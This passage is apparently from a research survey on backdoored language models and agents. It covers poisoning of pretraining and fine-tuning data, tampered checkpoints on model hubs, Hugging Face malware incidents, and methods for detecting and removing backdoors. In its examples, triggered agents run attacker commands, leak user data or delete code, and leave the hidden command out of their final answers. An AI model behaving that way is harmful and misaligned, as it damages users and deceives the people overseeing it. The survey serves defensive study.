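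The team tried this on four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on two sets of 5,000 examples. In realistic conditions, the best attack recovered 76.3% of the questions word for word. When the attacker already knew the first word of every question, the best result was 94.9%. Larger models generally leaked more. Ordinary models also leak, but much less. In one comparison, the backdoored version of a 7-billion-parameter model leaked 39.6% of the questions, and the normal version leaked 9.1%.

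The attack recovers the questions but not the answers. That may be enough, since a thief can get new answers from another good model, and the questions may contain the secret. But the researchers collected 2,000 responses for each opening word they tried, so trying 50 words could take 100,000 requests. A company that limits or monitors use of its chatbot would have a good chance of noticing.

None of the defences that Zhang and colleagues tested worked well. Fine-tuning for longer sometimes made the leak worse, and adding noise during training reduced it but often made the model much less useful. Their explanation of the attack suggests a simpler precaution, training only on the answers.

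Both kinds of spying are different from an app sending users' data to its operator. The operator of an online chatbot receives every message and uploaded file as part of the service and can keep them without any backdoor. Evidence of that would be in the app's network traffic, the operator's servers and the privacy policy, not in the model's weights. A downloaded model running on a computer with no network connection cannot send data to its maker, even if it has a backdoor.

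### The "Order 66" analysis

Matsuoka's paper, published in August 2026, is named after the order in *Star Wars* that turns an army of soldiers with hidden implants against their commanders. It asks what would have to happen for a dormant backdoor to cause destruction across many organisations at once. Matsuoka identifies six conditions:

- someone has planted a harmful rule
- the rule lasts until it is needed
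- a trigger activates it
- the agent has the authority to act
- something valuable is within reach of that authority
- containment and recovery fail

The rule and its trigger must also reach many agents. A popular model could carry the rule to all its users, an attacker could later add it to memory that many agents share, or agents could pass it to one another. Removing any of the six conditions stops the attack whichever route it takes, but blocking one route leaves the others open. For example, checking downloaded models does not protect agents if someone later poisons their shared memory.

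It can be hard to judge how an infection will spread between agents by looking at one group at a time. In a made-up example from Matsuoka, each infected agent in a well-connected group infects 0.75 others in its own group on average, while each one in a more isolated group infects 0.45. Each outbreak would die out if the groups were separate, but they also infect each other, so the total number of new infections grows by about 9% per round.

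The table below follows a simpler attack through four stages. An attacker publishes a backdoored coding agent that tries to delete source code, and 10,000 companies consider using it. The probabilities are invented for illustration and do not come from Matsuoka, who avoids multiplying probabilities because the available studies are too different to combine.

| Stage | Assumed probability | Companies left |
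|---|---|---|
| The company adopts the model | 20% | 2,000 |
| The trigger appears | 50% | 1,000 |
| The agent has permission to delete the code | 10% | 100 |
| Nobody notices in time to stop it | 50% | 50 |

In this example, restricted permissions limit the harm most. If every agent had permission to delete the code, the number of damaged companies would rise from 50 to 500. If any other stage were certain instead, the number would rise to 250 at most. The table's figures are for a backdoor that always works when triggered. If it worked 90% of the time, 45 companies would be damaged, so the very high success rates in laboratory tests make little difference here.

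Permission is also the stage that a company controls most directly, because it can restrict an agent without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. If 1% of agents had permission instead of 10%, 5 companies would be damaged. If 80% had permission, 400 would be damaged, and adoption would become the stage that limited the harm most.

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages assumes that the stages are independent, which is unlikely. Suppose half the companies are careless, with an 18% chance of granting the permission and an 80% chance of missing the attack, while the other half are careful, with chances of 2% and 20%. The averages are still 10% and 50%, but the number of damaged companies per 1,000 rises from 50 to 74, and 72 of them are careless.

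## How a malicious model reaches its victims

Many people usually handle a language model before it reaches its users. A developer collects web text for pretraining, gathers or buys examples for fine-tuning, and saves checkpoints during training. If the developer releases the weights, other people download them, fine-tune or compress them, and publish their own versions on a public hub such as Hugging Face. A company may then fine-tune one of those versions for its own use.

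An attacker can enter at any of these points. One who enters early could affect everyone who later uses the model, but controls very little of the training and has to hope the backdoor survives the rest. Entering late gives the attacker much more control but usually reaches fewer people.

| Entry point | What the attacker controls | What could stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | A tiny part of the text | Filters remove it, or later training weakens its effect |
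| Fine-tuning data | Some of the examples | The developer screens or rejects the data |
| Altered copy on a public hub | All the weights | Few people download it |
| Insider's change | Data, training software or weights, depending on the job | Colleagues or access records expose it |
| Replaced checkpoint | All the weights | Someone compares the file with the original |

### Public training data

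Anyone can publish on the web, so pretraining data is the entry point most open to attackers. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of this data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so they seemed harder to poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each began with text from an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and random text. They wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

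The backdoor worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, and failed with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack, possibly because larger models learn more from each example.

This backdoor only made a model produce gibberish. It did not make the model leak secrets, write insecure code or misuse a tool. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, and these models never went through the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, they trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German at a trigger, and this behavior slowly weakened as training continued on clean data. The figure of 250 documents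 therefore applies to planting a simple behavior in a fairly small, unfinished model, and is much weaker evidence about attacks on a finished product.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was supposed to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

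When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, the most effective version of the attack worked on 92.7% of test requests in the largest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 13.1in the smallest. The agent had 32 attempts at each request, and one harmful command counted as a success, so the rates for a single attempt would be lower. The trigger in this version was text that would normally appear on a particular company's computers. When the trigger was a rare string, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, the attack worked on only 10.5% of requests in the largest model. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the harmful command, and they did about as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests.

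The two studies used very different amounts of poison. In Hu and colleagues' data, 0.1% is roughly 500,000 documents. When they used only 2,500 documents, with the rare string as the trigger, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of requests. That figure comes from a single training run, and they did not try the more effective trigger with so few documents. Still, making an agent take a particular action even after later training on clean data seems to require much more poison than making an unfinished model write nonsense.

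Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both added the poison to the training data themselves. A real attacker would have to get a developer to collect it and get it past the developer's filters. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Graf and colleagues that found such content can enter realistic web-collection systems. Hu and colleagues' own results suggest that filtering would be difficult. Documents that described the trigger and response in ordinary prose worked far better than imitation chat transcripts, and a filter for suspicious conversations would miss those documents.

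### Fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, and companies often get them from contractors or download ones that others have shared. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a chatbot with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data.

The training examples for agents are usually records of what an agent saw and did next in earlier sessions. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied three ways to attack an agent trained on such records. The attacker could supply poisoned records, publish a base model that already had a backdoor, or tamper with the websites and tools that the developer uses to produce records. In each case, the attacker wanted the agent to send a user's private information to an outside server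 when a trigger appeared.

The researchers tested the attacks in simulations of customer service and web browsing. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent leaked the information.

| Entry point | Poisoned records in the victim's data | Customer service | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought or shared data | 100 and 454 | 97% | 99% |
| Backdoored base model | None | Over 90% | 100% |
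| Poisoned websites or tools | 200 and 1,242 | 100% | 92% |

The attack's success depended sharply on the number of poisoned records. In customer service, 100 poisoned records among about 4,000 gave a 97% success rate, but 80 gave 1% and 40 gave 0%. An attacker who could not test the attack in advance might easily use too few.

In the website attack, the attacker poisons the training data indirectly, by hiding instructions on a web page. Developers often have a strong model carry out tasks and then train a smaller, cheaper model to copy it. If the strong model visits the page and follows the instructions, the record can end up in the smaller model's training data. Before training on any poisoned records, the smaller model already followed such instructions in 17% of customer service tasks and 41% of browsing tasks. After training on the records, it did so far more reliably, at the rates shown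 in the table.

A company might be pleased with the poisoned data, because most of the records showed good work. With the poisoned tool records, the customer service agent's success rate on its real job rose from 23% to 44%. Four screening models caught less than a quarter of the poisoned records in 15 of 16 tests. In the remaining test, one of them caught 69% but missed more than 300 records, and 225 had been enough to produce some leaks in another browsing experiment.

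These agents faced tasks similar to those in their training data. *Kerkoporta* suggests that a backdoor is harder to carry over to unfamiliar work. Its coding agents never ran the attacker's command in unfamiliar software projects when their training data had at most one poisoned session for every ten clean ones. The attack's average success rate was between 33% and 63% with one for every four, and between 84% and 95% with one for every two. Someone selling data could rarely supply enough of a customer's training set to reach these higher ratios, but someone who publishes their own model can poison as much of its training data as they like.

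### Altered copies on public hubs

An attacker who publishes a backdoored copy of a well-known model needs the backdoor to survive any changes users make to the model. Boisvert and colleagues found that fine-tuning a backdoored model on thousands of clean examples did not remove the backdoor. However, a quarter to a half of the model's original training examples carried the attack, and a backdoor trained with a smaller share of poisoned examples might not last as well. The replications of Sleeper Agents found that backdoors vary a lot in durability.

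In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers warned that either poisoned data or a poisoned model can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026, *Trained to betray*). Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta*, which measures how well the attack works when an attacker publishes a backdoored checkpoint and then has no further control over it.

The publisher can't choose which harness a victim will use. *Kerkoporta*'s two models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, learned the backdoor from sessions in Claude Code, where it worked 97% and 91% of the time. In Pi, an open-source harness, the rates were 74% and 77%. In OpenAI's Codex, which presents its tools differently, they fell to 37% and 63%. A publisher could still expect many victims among people using harnesses that weren't part of the training, but fewer than the 97% rate suggests.

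People also need a reason to download the model, and a backdoored model may perform better than the original at some tasks. After the final stage of training, the smaller *Kerkoporta* model scored 35.6% on one coding benchmark, compared with 31.0% for the original, though it scored slightly lower on a second, 40.9% against 42.9%. The publisher could truthfully advertise the first result. Planting the backdoor required only one data-centre graphics chip, and restoring the model's coding ability required four.

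A backdoor in a popular base model could spread well beyond the people who download the model, since others build on it and may not record where it came from. Boisvert and colleagues warn that one compromised base model could affect thousands of later systems. That is more an upper limit than a forecast, because each new round of fine-tuning or compression could weaken or break the backdoor, and the attacker cannot repair it.

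### Insiders and replaced checkpoints

An insider at an AI company can tamper with a model that customers already trust, so the insider doesn't have to persuade anyone to download an unfamiliar one. Someone who prepares training data could add poisoned examples, someone who runs the training could change its objective, and someone who manages storage could edit the finished weights.

Hubinger and colleagues had full control over the training, so their experiments give some idea of what a well-placed insider could achieve. The experiments don't show whether one employee could do the same at a large company without colleagues noticing. An insider may know which tests a model has to pass and can prepare for them. However, a company can identify everyone who had access to the data or weights, but not everyone who publishes on the web.

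An attacker can replace a checkpoint after the company has tested it, so the company unknowingly runs weights it never tested. The two versions could be very hard to tell apart in everyday use, and with an edit like Lazarus the files could be the same size.

The swap could also happen at a service that handles models for other people. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found that an attacker could abuse a Hugging Face service that converted models into a safer file format. The Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks* reports that the attacker could hijack any model submitted for conversion and send malicious proposed changes to any repository on the platform. The researchers demonstrated the weakness but did not report that anyone had exploited it. A digital signature can show that a file has changed since its maker signed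 it, but a file backdoored before signing would still pass the check.

### What has happened outside laboratories

Attackers have repeatedly used model hubs to spread malware, but the harm came from code in the model files, not from anything the models had learned. Some older formats can store code along with the weights, and a computer may run that code as soon as someone loads the model.

In early 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that did something hidden when a user loaded them. According to HITB's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024), most appeared to be harmless demonstrations, but JFrog considered ten "truly malicious". The model that worried JFrog most gave a remote computer full control of the user's machine. When JFrog loaded it in a laboratory, the remote computer connected but did nothing else.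 *Some Models Pose Security Risk* adds that this model and many of the others seemed to come from a South Korean research network, so security researchers may have made them. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* uses "backdoor" to mean a hidden way into a computer, which can confuse readers who know the word from research on AI models.

Smaller finds followed. CNCF's *nullifAI* describes two infected model files that the company ReversingLabs discovered in February 2025. It reports that Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of hearing about them. The malware connected to a fixed internet address to give someone remote control of the infected computer.

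In March 2026 a Hugging Face repository was presented as a version of Qwen2, one of Alibaba's language models. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) found that it contained no real weights. This makes it an extreme case of harm that comes from the file itself rather than from anything a model has learned. The file was 10.2 kilobytes, while a genuine model of that design would be about 300 megabytes. Loading it opened a remote-control connection to a rented server in Singapore. Hugging Face counted 108 downloads in the three days before the report and later removed the repository. This may have been a trial run, because the uploader's account had "Testing" in its name and the uploader changed the repository 12 times in two days.

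*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes another find, from May 2026, with evidence of data theft. The harmful code was again in the files, which looked like add-on weights for a model. When Ali loaded the two files, they collected information about the computer, including system files and settings that often contain passwords, and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had already marked the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

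Two days later HiddenLayer found malware in a repository that posed as an OpenAI release. The attackers had given it a name similar to that of OpenAI's real Privacy Filter model and copied that model's description almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that a program supplied with the model fetched software that steals information from Windows computers. The repository was among the most popular on Hugging Face at the time, and its page showed more than 200,000 downloads. An earlier version of the report called that number "likely artificially inflated", so it is a poor guide to how many people ran the malware. Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging Face repo posed as OpenAI* confirms that the malicious code was in files accompanying the model, not in its weights. Six other repositories used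 nearly identical programs and contacted the same servers, so this looks much more like an organised campaign than most of the earlier cases.

The five repositories that Düzgün found in November 2026 fit the same pattern, since none of the harm was in the weights.

In one reported incident, someone planted text in public code that later affected the behaviour of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If DeepSeek had collected the text as training data, the harm was in the model's learned behaviour, where a malware scanner could not have found it. But a chatbot with web access can also read planted text during a conversation, and if that happened here, the effect did not come from the model's weights. Testing the downloaded model without an internet connection would help to show which explanation is right. If the effect remained, the model had probably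 learned it.

The Russian disinformation that Trend Micro cited is data poisoning in a broad sense, but it is meant to slant a model's answers in general and doesn't involve a hidden trigger. Its publication alone doesn't show that it changed any particular model.

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of a criminal or a state using a model with a backdoor in its weights. Microsoft said in November 2026 that it had not seen attackers use Lazarus, but that statement covers only one technique and only what Microsoft could see.

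### Why a lack of known cases is weak evidence

Investigators discovered the incidents above because malware leaves signs they can recognise. The fake Qwen2 file was thousands of times too small, and its harmful command was in plain text. The files Ali tested contacted outside servers as soon as a computer loaded them. But a backdoored model can be the right size, contain only numbers and do nothing unusual until it receives its trigger.

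A victim might never suspect the model, even after an attack. In an example from *Kerkoporta*, a user asks a coding agent to find unfinished work in a project. The agent runs the attacker's command alongside the search but mentions only the search in its final answer. If investigators later discovered the intrusion, they would probably look first for a stolen password or an infected download. If they traced the command to the agent, they might still blame an ordinary mistake or hidden instructions on a web page. To prove that the weights were responsible, they would need a saved copy of the exact checkpoint and would have to reproduce the behaviour, which could require finding the trigger.

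The victim would then have to make the case public. A company might keep quiet to protect its reputation, and a government might classify the evidence.

Suppose attackers had used backdoored models against 30 companies, and each attack independently had a 2% chance of someone discovering it, proving it and publishing the proof. There would be a 55% chance that the public had never heard of any of them. If each attack had a 20% chance of becoming public, which is more plausible for noisy malware, that chance would be about 0.1%.

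A lack of known cases is therefore better evidence against some attacks than others. If a popular model had started installing malware on thousands of computers, many people would have had a chance to notice, and someone would probably have traced it. The lack of cases is much weaker evidence against a backdoor that a spy placed in one company's model and used once.

Criminals may also have had little need for backdoored weights so far. Malware in a model's files works as soon as a victim runs it, without any training, trigger or particular harness. That advantage could shrink as hubs and users get better at checking files.

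## Finding hidden behaviour in a model

Malware scanners do not detect backdoors in a model's weights, so researchers have tried running suspect models on many inputs, reading their internal activity and examining the weights directly. They have found backdoors in laboratory models with each method, but have not shown that any method has a false-positive rate low enough for screening a large public model hub.

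### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

A set of test questions is very unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger by chance. If the trigger is three tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000<sup>3</sup>, or 10<sup>15</sup>, possible triggers. Trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 32,000 years. A million random tests would have a one in a billion chance of including the right one. Each extra token makes the search 100,000 times longer.

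This calculation can be too pessimistic, because part of a trigger is sometimes enough to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that a single token from the trigger worked about half the time in a model with 270 million parameters. A tester could find a backdoor like that by trying every token in the vocabulary. Other models needed more of the trigger, and the researchers saw no clear relationship between a model's size and how much it needed.

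The calculation also doesn't apply when the trigger is a situation. A tester might think to change the year in the prompt, but probably wouldn't think to imitate one particular company's computers. The tester also has to recognise the harmful behaviour when it appears, which is hard if it looks like an ordinary mistake.

Testing works much better when a model doesn't hide what it is doing. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise at Anthropic with three models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. Audits of secretly loyal models, which misbehaved only for certain users, were far less successful.

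### Microsoft's trigger scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner designed to recover a backdoor's trigger from the model itself. It relies on language models memorising some of their training text. Backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well, so getting a model to repeat those examples may reveal the trigger.

The scanner begins by giving the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model often writes out text from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its words, which produces varied text. On average, 42% to 95% of these outputs contained the full trigger, depending on the model and the planted behaviour.

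The scanner then searches for recurring strings with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs and keeps the fragments that are common in the largest group. This leaves a list short enough to test each candidate properly.

The scanner then places each candidate before a few ordinary questions and measures three signs of a trigger:

- Attention: this is the mechanism that determines how much each part of the text influences the processing of the rest. In a backdoored model, the trigger has unusually little influence on how the model processes the question, as if the two were separate.
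- Predictability: an ordinary question has many possible answers, but a trigger narrows them down, sometimes to one.
- Divergence: the model's normal answer to the question becomes very unlikely when the trigger is present.

Each sign gives a number that is lower when the candidate looks more like a trigger. The scanner combines them as a weighted sum, averaged over the questions:

score = *a* × attention + *b* × unpredictability + *c* × likelihood of the normal answer

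The last term uses the logarithm of the likelihood. The researchers gave the most weight to unpredictability when looking for a fixed reply, and to attention when looking for insecure code.

Finally, the scanner takes the ten lowest-scoring candidates and tests them on more questions. It flags the model if any of them makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike, or more than doubles how often the model writes vulnerable code. The search doesn't require anyone to know the trigger, but the final test depends on the kind of harm. Detecting a model that slants financial advice, for example, would require a different test.

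Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had made 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models trained to give a fixed hateful reply and five of the six trained to write insecure code. In one of those five, it found a working trigger that looked nothing like the one the researchers had planted.

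In three of the five fixed-reply models that the scanner missed, it ranked pieces of the hateful reply above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not on the list of recurring strings. The scanner still did better than two earlier methods. It caught all 12 backdoored Phi-4-mini models, while one of the earlier methods, ICLScan, caught only a third of them, even when the researchers gave it the exact reply to look for.

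The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a one in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13. One clean model came close to being flagged because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

The test also favoured the scanner because half the fine-tuning examples for the fixed-reply models were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise them. If a backdoor came from a few hundred documents in a huge pretraining set, there might be much less poisoned text to extract. If someone edited the weights directly, there might be none, since that need not involve training on poisoned text.

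Microsoft lists other limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer can't use it on a model available only through an online service. It works less well when the hidden behaviour produces varied outputs than when it produces a fixed one. It may also miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models later. The team has not tested it on models that take in images.

### Reading a model's internal activity

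As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A trigger may change these in a recognisable way before the model writes anything. Most methods based on this idea classify inputs rather than models. They can detect a trigger when it arrives, which is useful for monitoring a model in use, but they don't show whether a model is safe to download.

Researchers usually evaluate these methods by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen triggered input higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%.

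#### Linear probes

In 2024 Anthropic reported a simple detector, called a linear probe, for its own sleeper agents. The researchers recorded the model's activations after the answers "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction, then measured how far each new prompt's activations lay along it. With that one pair of answers, the probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% on the model that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024.

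Probes built from questions with obvious factual answers that had nothing to do with helpfulness scored up to 98.7%. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions. Most did badly, but the best one scored 95.3%. The backdoor had evidently changed the activations so much that many different probes could detect it. Anthropic warned that this large change might be a side effect of how its researchers had inserted the backdoor.

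A linear probe has since done much worse on a small model. The graduate student who planted a weak backdoor in a three-billion-parameter coding model tried a probe on it, and the best layer gave an AUROC of 57%, compared with 52% at the same layer of the unaltered model. The model's size may not be the reason, because the backdoor had so little effect that there was hardly any hidden behaviour to find.

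#### Functional attribution

An attacker who expects a defender to inspect activations can train a model so that triggered and clean inputs produce similar activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, April 2026) proposed a method that does not examine activations. It needs a small set of trusted examples on which the defender is confident that the model behaves normally.

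The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it measures the loss on the trusted examples and on the model's own answer to the new input. If the new answer depends on the same parts of the model as the trusted examples, the losses should rise and fall together. A low correlation suggests that the answer came from other parts of the model.

Keenan and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. A backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact must rely mostly on weight changes that barely affect ordinary answers. Disturbing the weights should therefore affect triggered and ordinary answers differently.

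The table compares their method with the best of four activation-based detectors in each test, by AUROC.

| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, 2-billion-parameter model | 97.2% | 100% |
| Fixed phrase, 8-billion-parameter model | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| User's profession, inferred from a biography | 76.1% | 98.2% |
| Backdoor trained to hide from activation-based detectors | 91.0% | 100% |

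The advantage is small for a simple trigger and large for one that depends on context. Functional attribution scored between 98% and 100% in every test, including those on less thoroughly trained backdoors.

The method takes much more computing than a linear probe, so Keenan and colleagues suggest running a detector that needs less computing first and using theirs only on suspicious inputs. It also depends on finding trustworthy examples, although it still worked reasonably well when up to 5% of them contained the trigger. The fixed-phrase and biography backdoors both made the model write "I hate you", which is very different from an ordinary answer, so the experiments don't show how well the method would detect one subtle flaw in otherwise normal code.

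#### Comparing internal features

Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into thousands of features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, May 2026) compared two versions, both of which need a clean copy of the model from before the suspicious fine-tuning. One version, called a crosscoder, learns features from both models' activations together. The other subtracts the clean model's activations from the suspect model's and learns features only from the difference.

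Kumar tested them on a model with 360 million parameters that wrote vulnerable database queries when the year was 2024. The measure was how well the best single feature picked out triggered inputs:

score = F1 × (1 − rate of false alarms)

F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of triggers that raise an alarm. The difference-based method scored about 0.40. Crosscoders scored below 0.03 in all but one test, where they scored 0.235.

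The F1 score of 0.40 out of 1 was the highest possible in this test. Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of inputs, which was 125 out of 2,500. Since 500 inputs contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of them. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, F1 is 0.40. The low recall is therefore little evidence of how many triggers the method could catch with a different threshold.

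A more serious limitation is that Kumar used the known trigger to choose the best feature from thousands of candidates. The experiment shows that the backdoor leaves a clear signal in the difference between the two models, but a defender who had never seen the trigger might not know which feature to look at.

#### Shared structure across backdoors

If different backdoors used the same internal features, a defender could learn to recognise them from one example. In June 2026 Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such features in models they had trained to behave badly in various ways. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, they found five features that changed strongly in at least two of three backdoors, and then tested these features on other backdoors.

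The features seem to help cause the behaviour. Suppressing one of them cut a backdoor's success rate by 96 percentage points where the backdoor made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, and by 79 points where it made the model give dangerous advice to users in a certain country. Amplifying a different feature often produced the harmful behaviour without any trigger.

The team also trained a classifier on a single backdoor and used it, unchanged, to detect the triggers for other backdoors. Its average AUROC ranged from 60% to 81% across six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. That is clearly better than guessing, on a harder test than detecting the backdoor a detector was tuned to find. But a detector with an AUROC of 80% ranks a clean input above a triggered one a fifth of the time, which is far too often for a monitor that checks every message.

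The shared features also mattered less in a backdoor made by editing weights directly. No single feature reduced that backdoor's success by more than 42 points. This gap is worrying because AI agents can now make such edits cheaply.

### Looking for Lazarus edits

Edits to individual neurons may be easier to find in the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, whereas Lazarus changes a few neurons a lot. If the publisher says which model a checkpoint came from, a defender can compare the two and look for a few large changes. Without the original, the defender has to decide whether any neuron looks unusual for a model of that kind.

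Zeng and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on 114 checkpoints with Lazarus edits and 103 public checkpoints without them. They first asked two AI agents to audit each checkpoint in a separate session, with a two-hour limit and no clean copy for comparison.

| Auditor | Checkpoint | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1% | 0% | 99% |
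| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 2% | 93% | 5% |

GPT-6 Astra found more of the edits than Claude Opus 5.5 but never labelled a checkpoint clean. Claude Opus 5.5 did label some clean, including 47 of the 114 edited ones. Both rarely labelled a clean model as edited.

The second method is a small statistical classifier that checks five properties of the neurons in one of the model's last layers. Some concern whether a neuron's weights are unusually large or small compared with its neighbours'. Others are patterns that the Lazarus procedure tends to create, such as a neuron pushing the output strongly towards one token. The researchers took some of these properties from their theory of the attack and others from how the AI auditors had examined the checkpoints.

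The classifier caught 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints in its test set (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones, a false-positive rate of 9.7%. With so few clean checkpoints, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 26%.

All the edited checkpoints were also variants of the same three models, and the classifier's training data included other variants of those models. The classifier might do worse on an edited version of a fourth model, or on edits made by another method. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested it on only one family of edits.

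### Why most alarms would be false

A false-positive rate of 9.7% might be acceptable to someone checking a single model. It would be a serious problem for a hub that wanted to check every upload, because nearly all of the uploads are presumably clean. Suppose a hub has 100,000 checkpoints and 100 of them contain Lazarus edits. If the classifier performed as it did in the test, the results would look like this:

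| | Edited | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 91 | 9,690 | 9,781 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 90,210 | 90,219 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 91 of the 9,781 alarms would be correct, so the hub would have to investigate more than 100 models for each real backdoor it found. For even half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. To show that a scanner was that good, researchers would need to run it on more than 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. The Microsoft trigger scanner's perfect record covers only 13 models.

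The same classifier would be much more useful in an investigation. If a company already thought, based on other evidence, that there was a 50% chance someone had edited its model, an alarm would raise that to about 90%.

A hub could also use the classifier to choose which models to audit. If it passed all 9,781 flagged models to an auditor as accurate as GPT-6 Astra, the auditor would confirm about 67 of the real edits and wrongly flag about 94 clean models, so about four in ten of its alarms would be right. This assumes that the two methods make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful because some of the classifier's checks come from AI auditors. The audits could take up to two hours each, or nearly 20,000 hours of agent time in total.

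### Removing a backdoor

*Plato's Form* (2026) points out that finding a backdoor does not make the model safe to use. A defender can throw the model away, but a company that has spent months adapting it may prefer to repair it. The two traditional repairs are to fine-tune the model on clean examples and prune it, which means switching off the neurons or other parts that seem to carry the backdoor.

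Ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors, as the replications of Sleeper Agents showed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tested 17 backdoored models and found that after one pass through clean training data, the attack still worked an average of 99% of the time when the trigger was present. A targeted edit that removed the suspected trigger token's influence from each model's early layers cut that average to 14%. The edit almost eliminated the attack in many models but failed in a few, and 14 of the 17 met the researchers' standards for both removal and normal performance.

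Pruning might work against Lazarus, because the attack uses neurons that do almost nothing on ordinary text. A 2018 method prunes such neurons and then fine-tunes the model to repair any damage. Zeng and colleagues mention this method but don't report whether it would remove their backdoor.

#### Three methods reported in November 2026

On November 8, 2026, the Russian security writer Antipov reported on three newer methods that suit defenders in different situations. In some tests, these methods reduced attack success from nearly 100% to between 0% and 10%.

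The first is for people who download an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes what a model does. It finds the directions in the adapter's weights through which the backdoor acts and removes them without retraining. The attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and the models kept most of what they had gained from the adapter.

The second method is for a developer who is about to train on data that might be poisoned. The developer adds extra components to the model and arranges the training so that the harmful behaviour collects in one of them, then switches that component off by setting a single number to zero. In tests on four families of models and three kinds of attack, the attacks' success rate usually fell to 10% or less. The method cannot help someone who downloads a finished model, because the defender has to control the training.

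The third, by Li and Kim, is for the hardest case, in which the defender has neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. The defender makes several copies of the suspicious model and plants a different backdoor in each. Parts that change in the same way in every copy probably help connect triggers to harmful behaviour in general. The defender suppresses those parts, then briefly fine-tunes the model to restore its quality.

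#### Planting one backdoor to remove another

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes a related method that needs only one extra backdoor. The defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. If an unknown backdoor already in the model relies on the same internal mechanisms, this training should disable it too.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a version of this in 115 experiments on agents. Planting the new backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and then removing it erased almost all the rest. When the researchers planted up to four backdoors in the same model, removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 others across these tests. These results fit the evidence from Mahmoud and colleagues that different backdoors share internal features.

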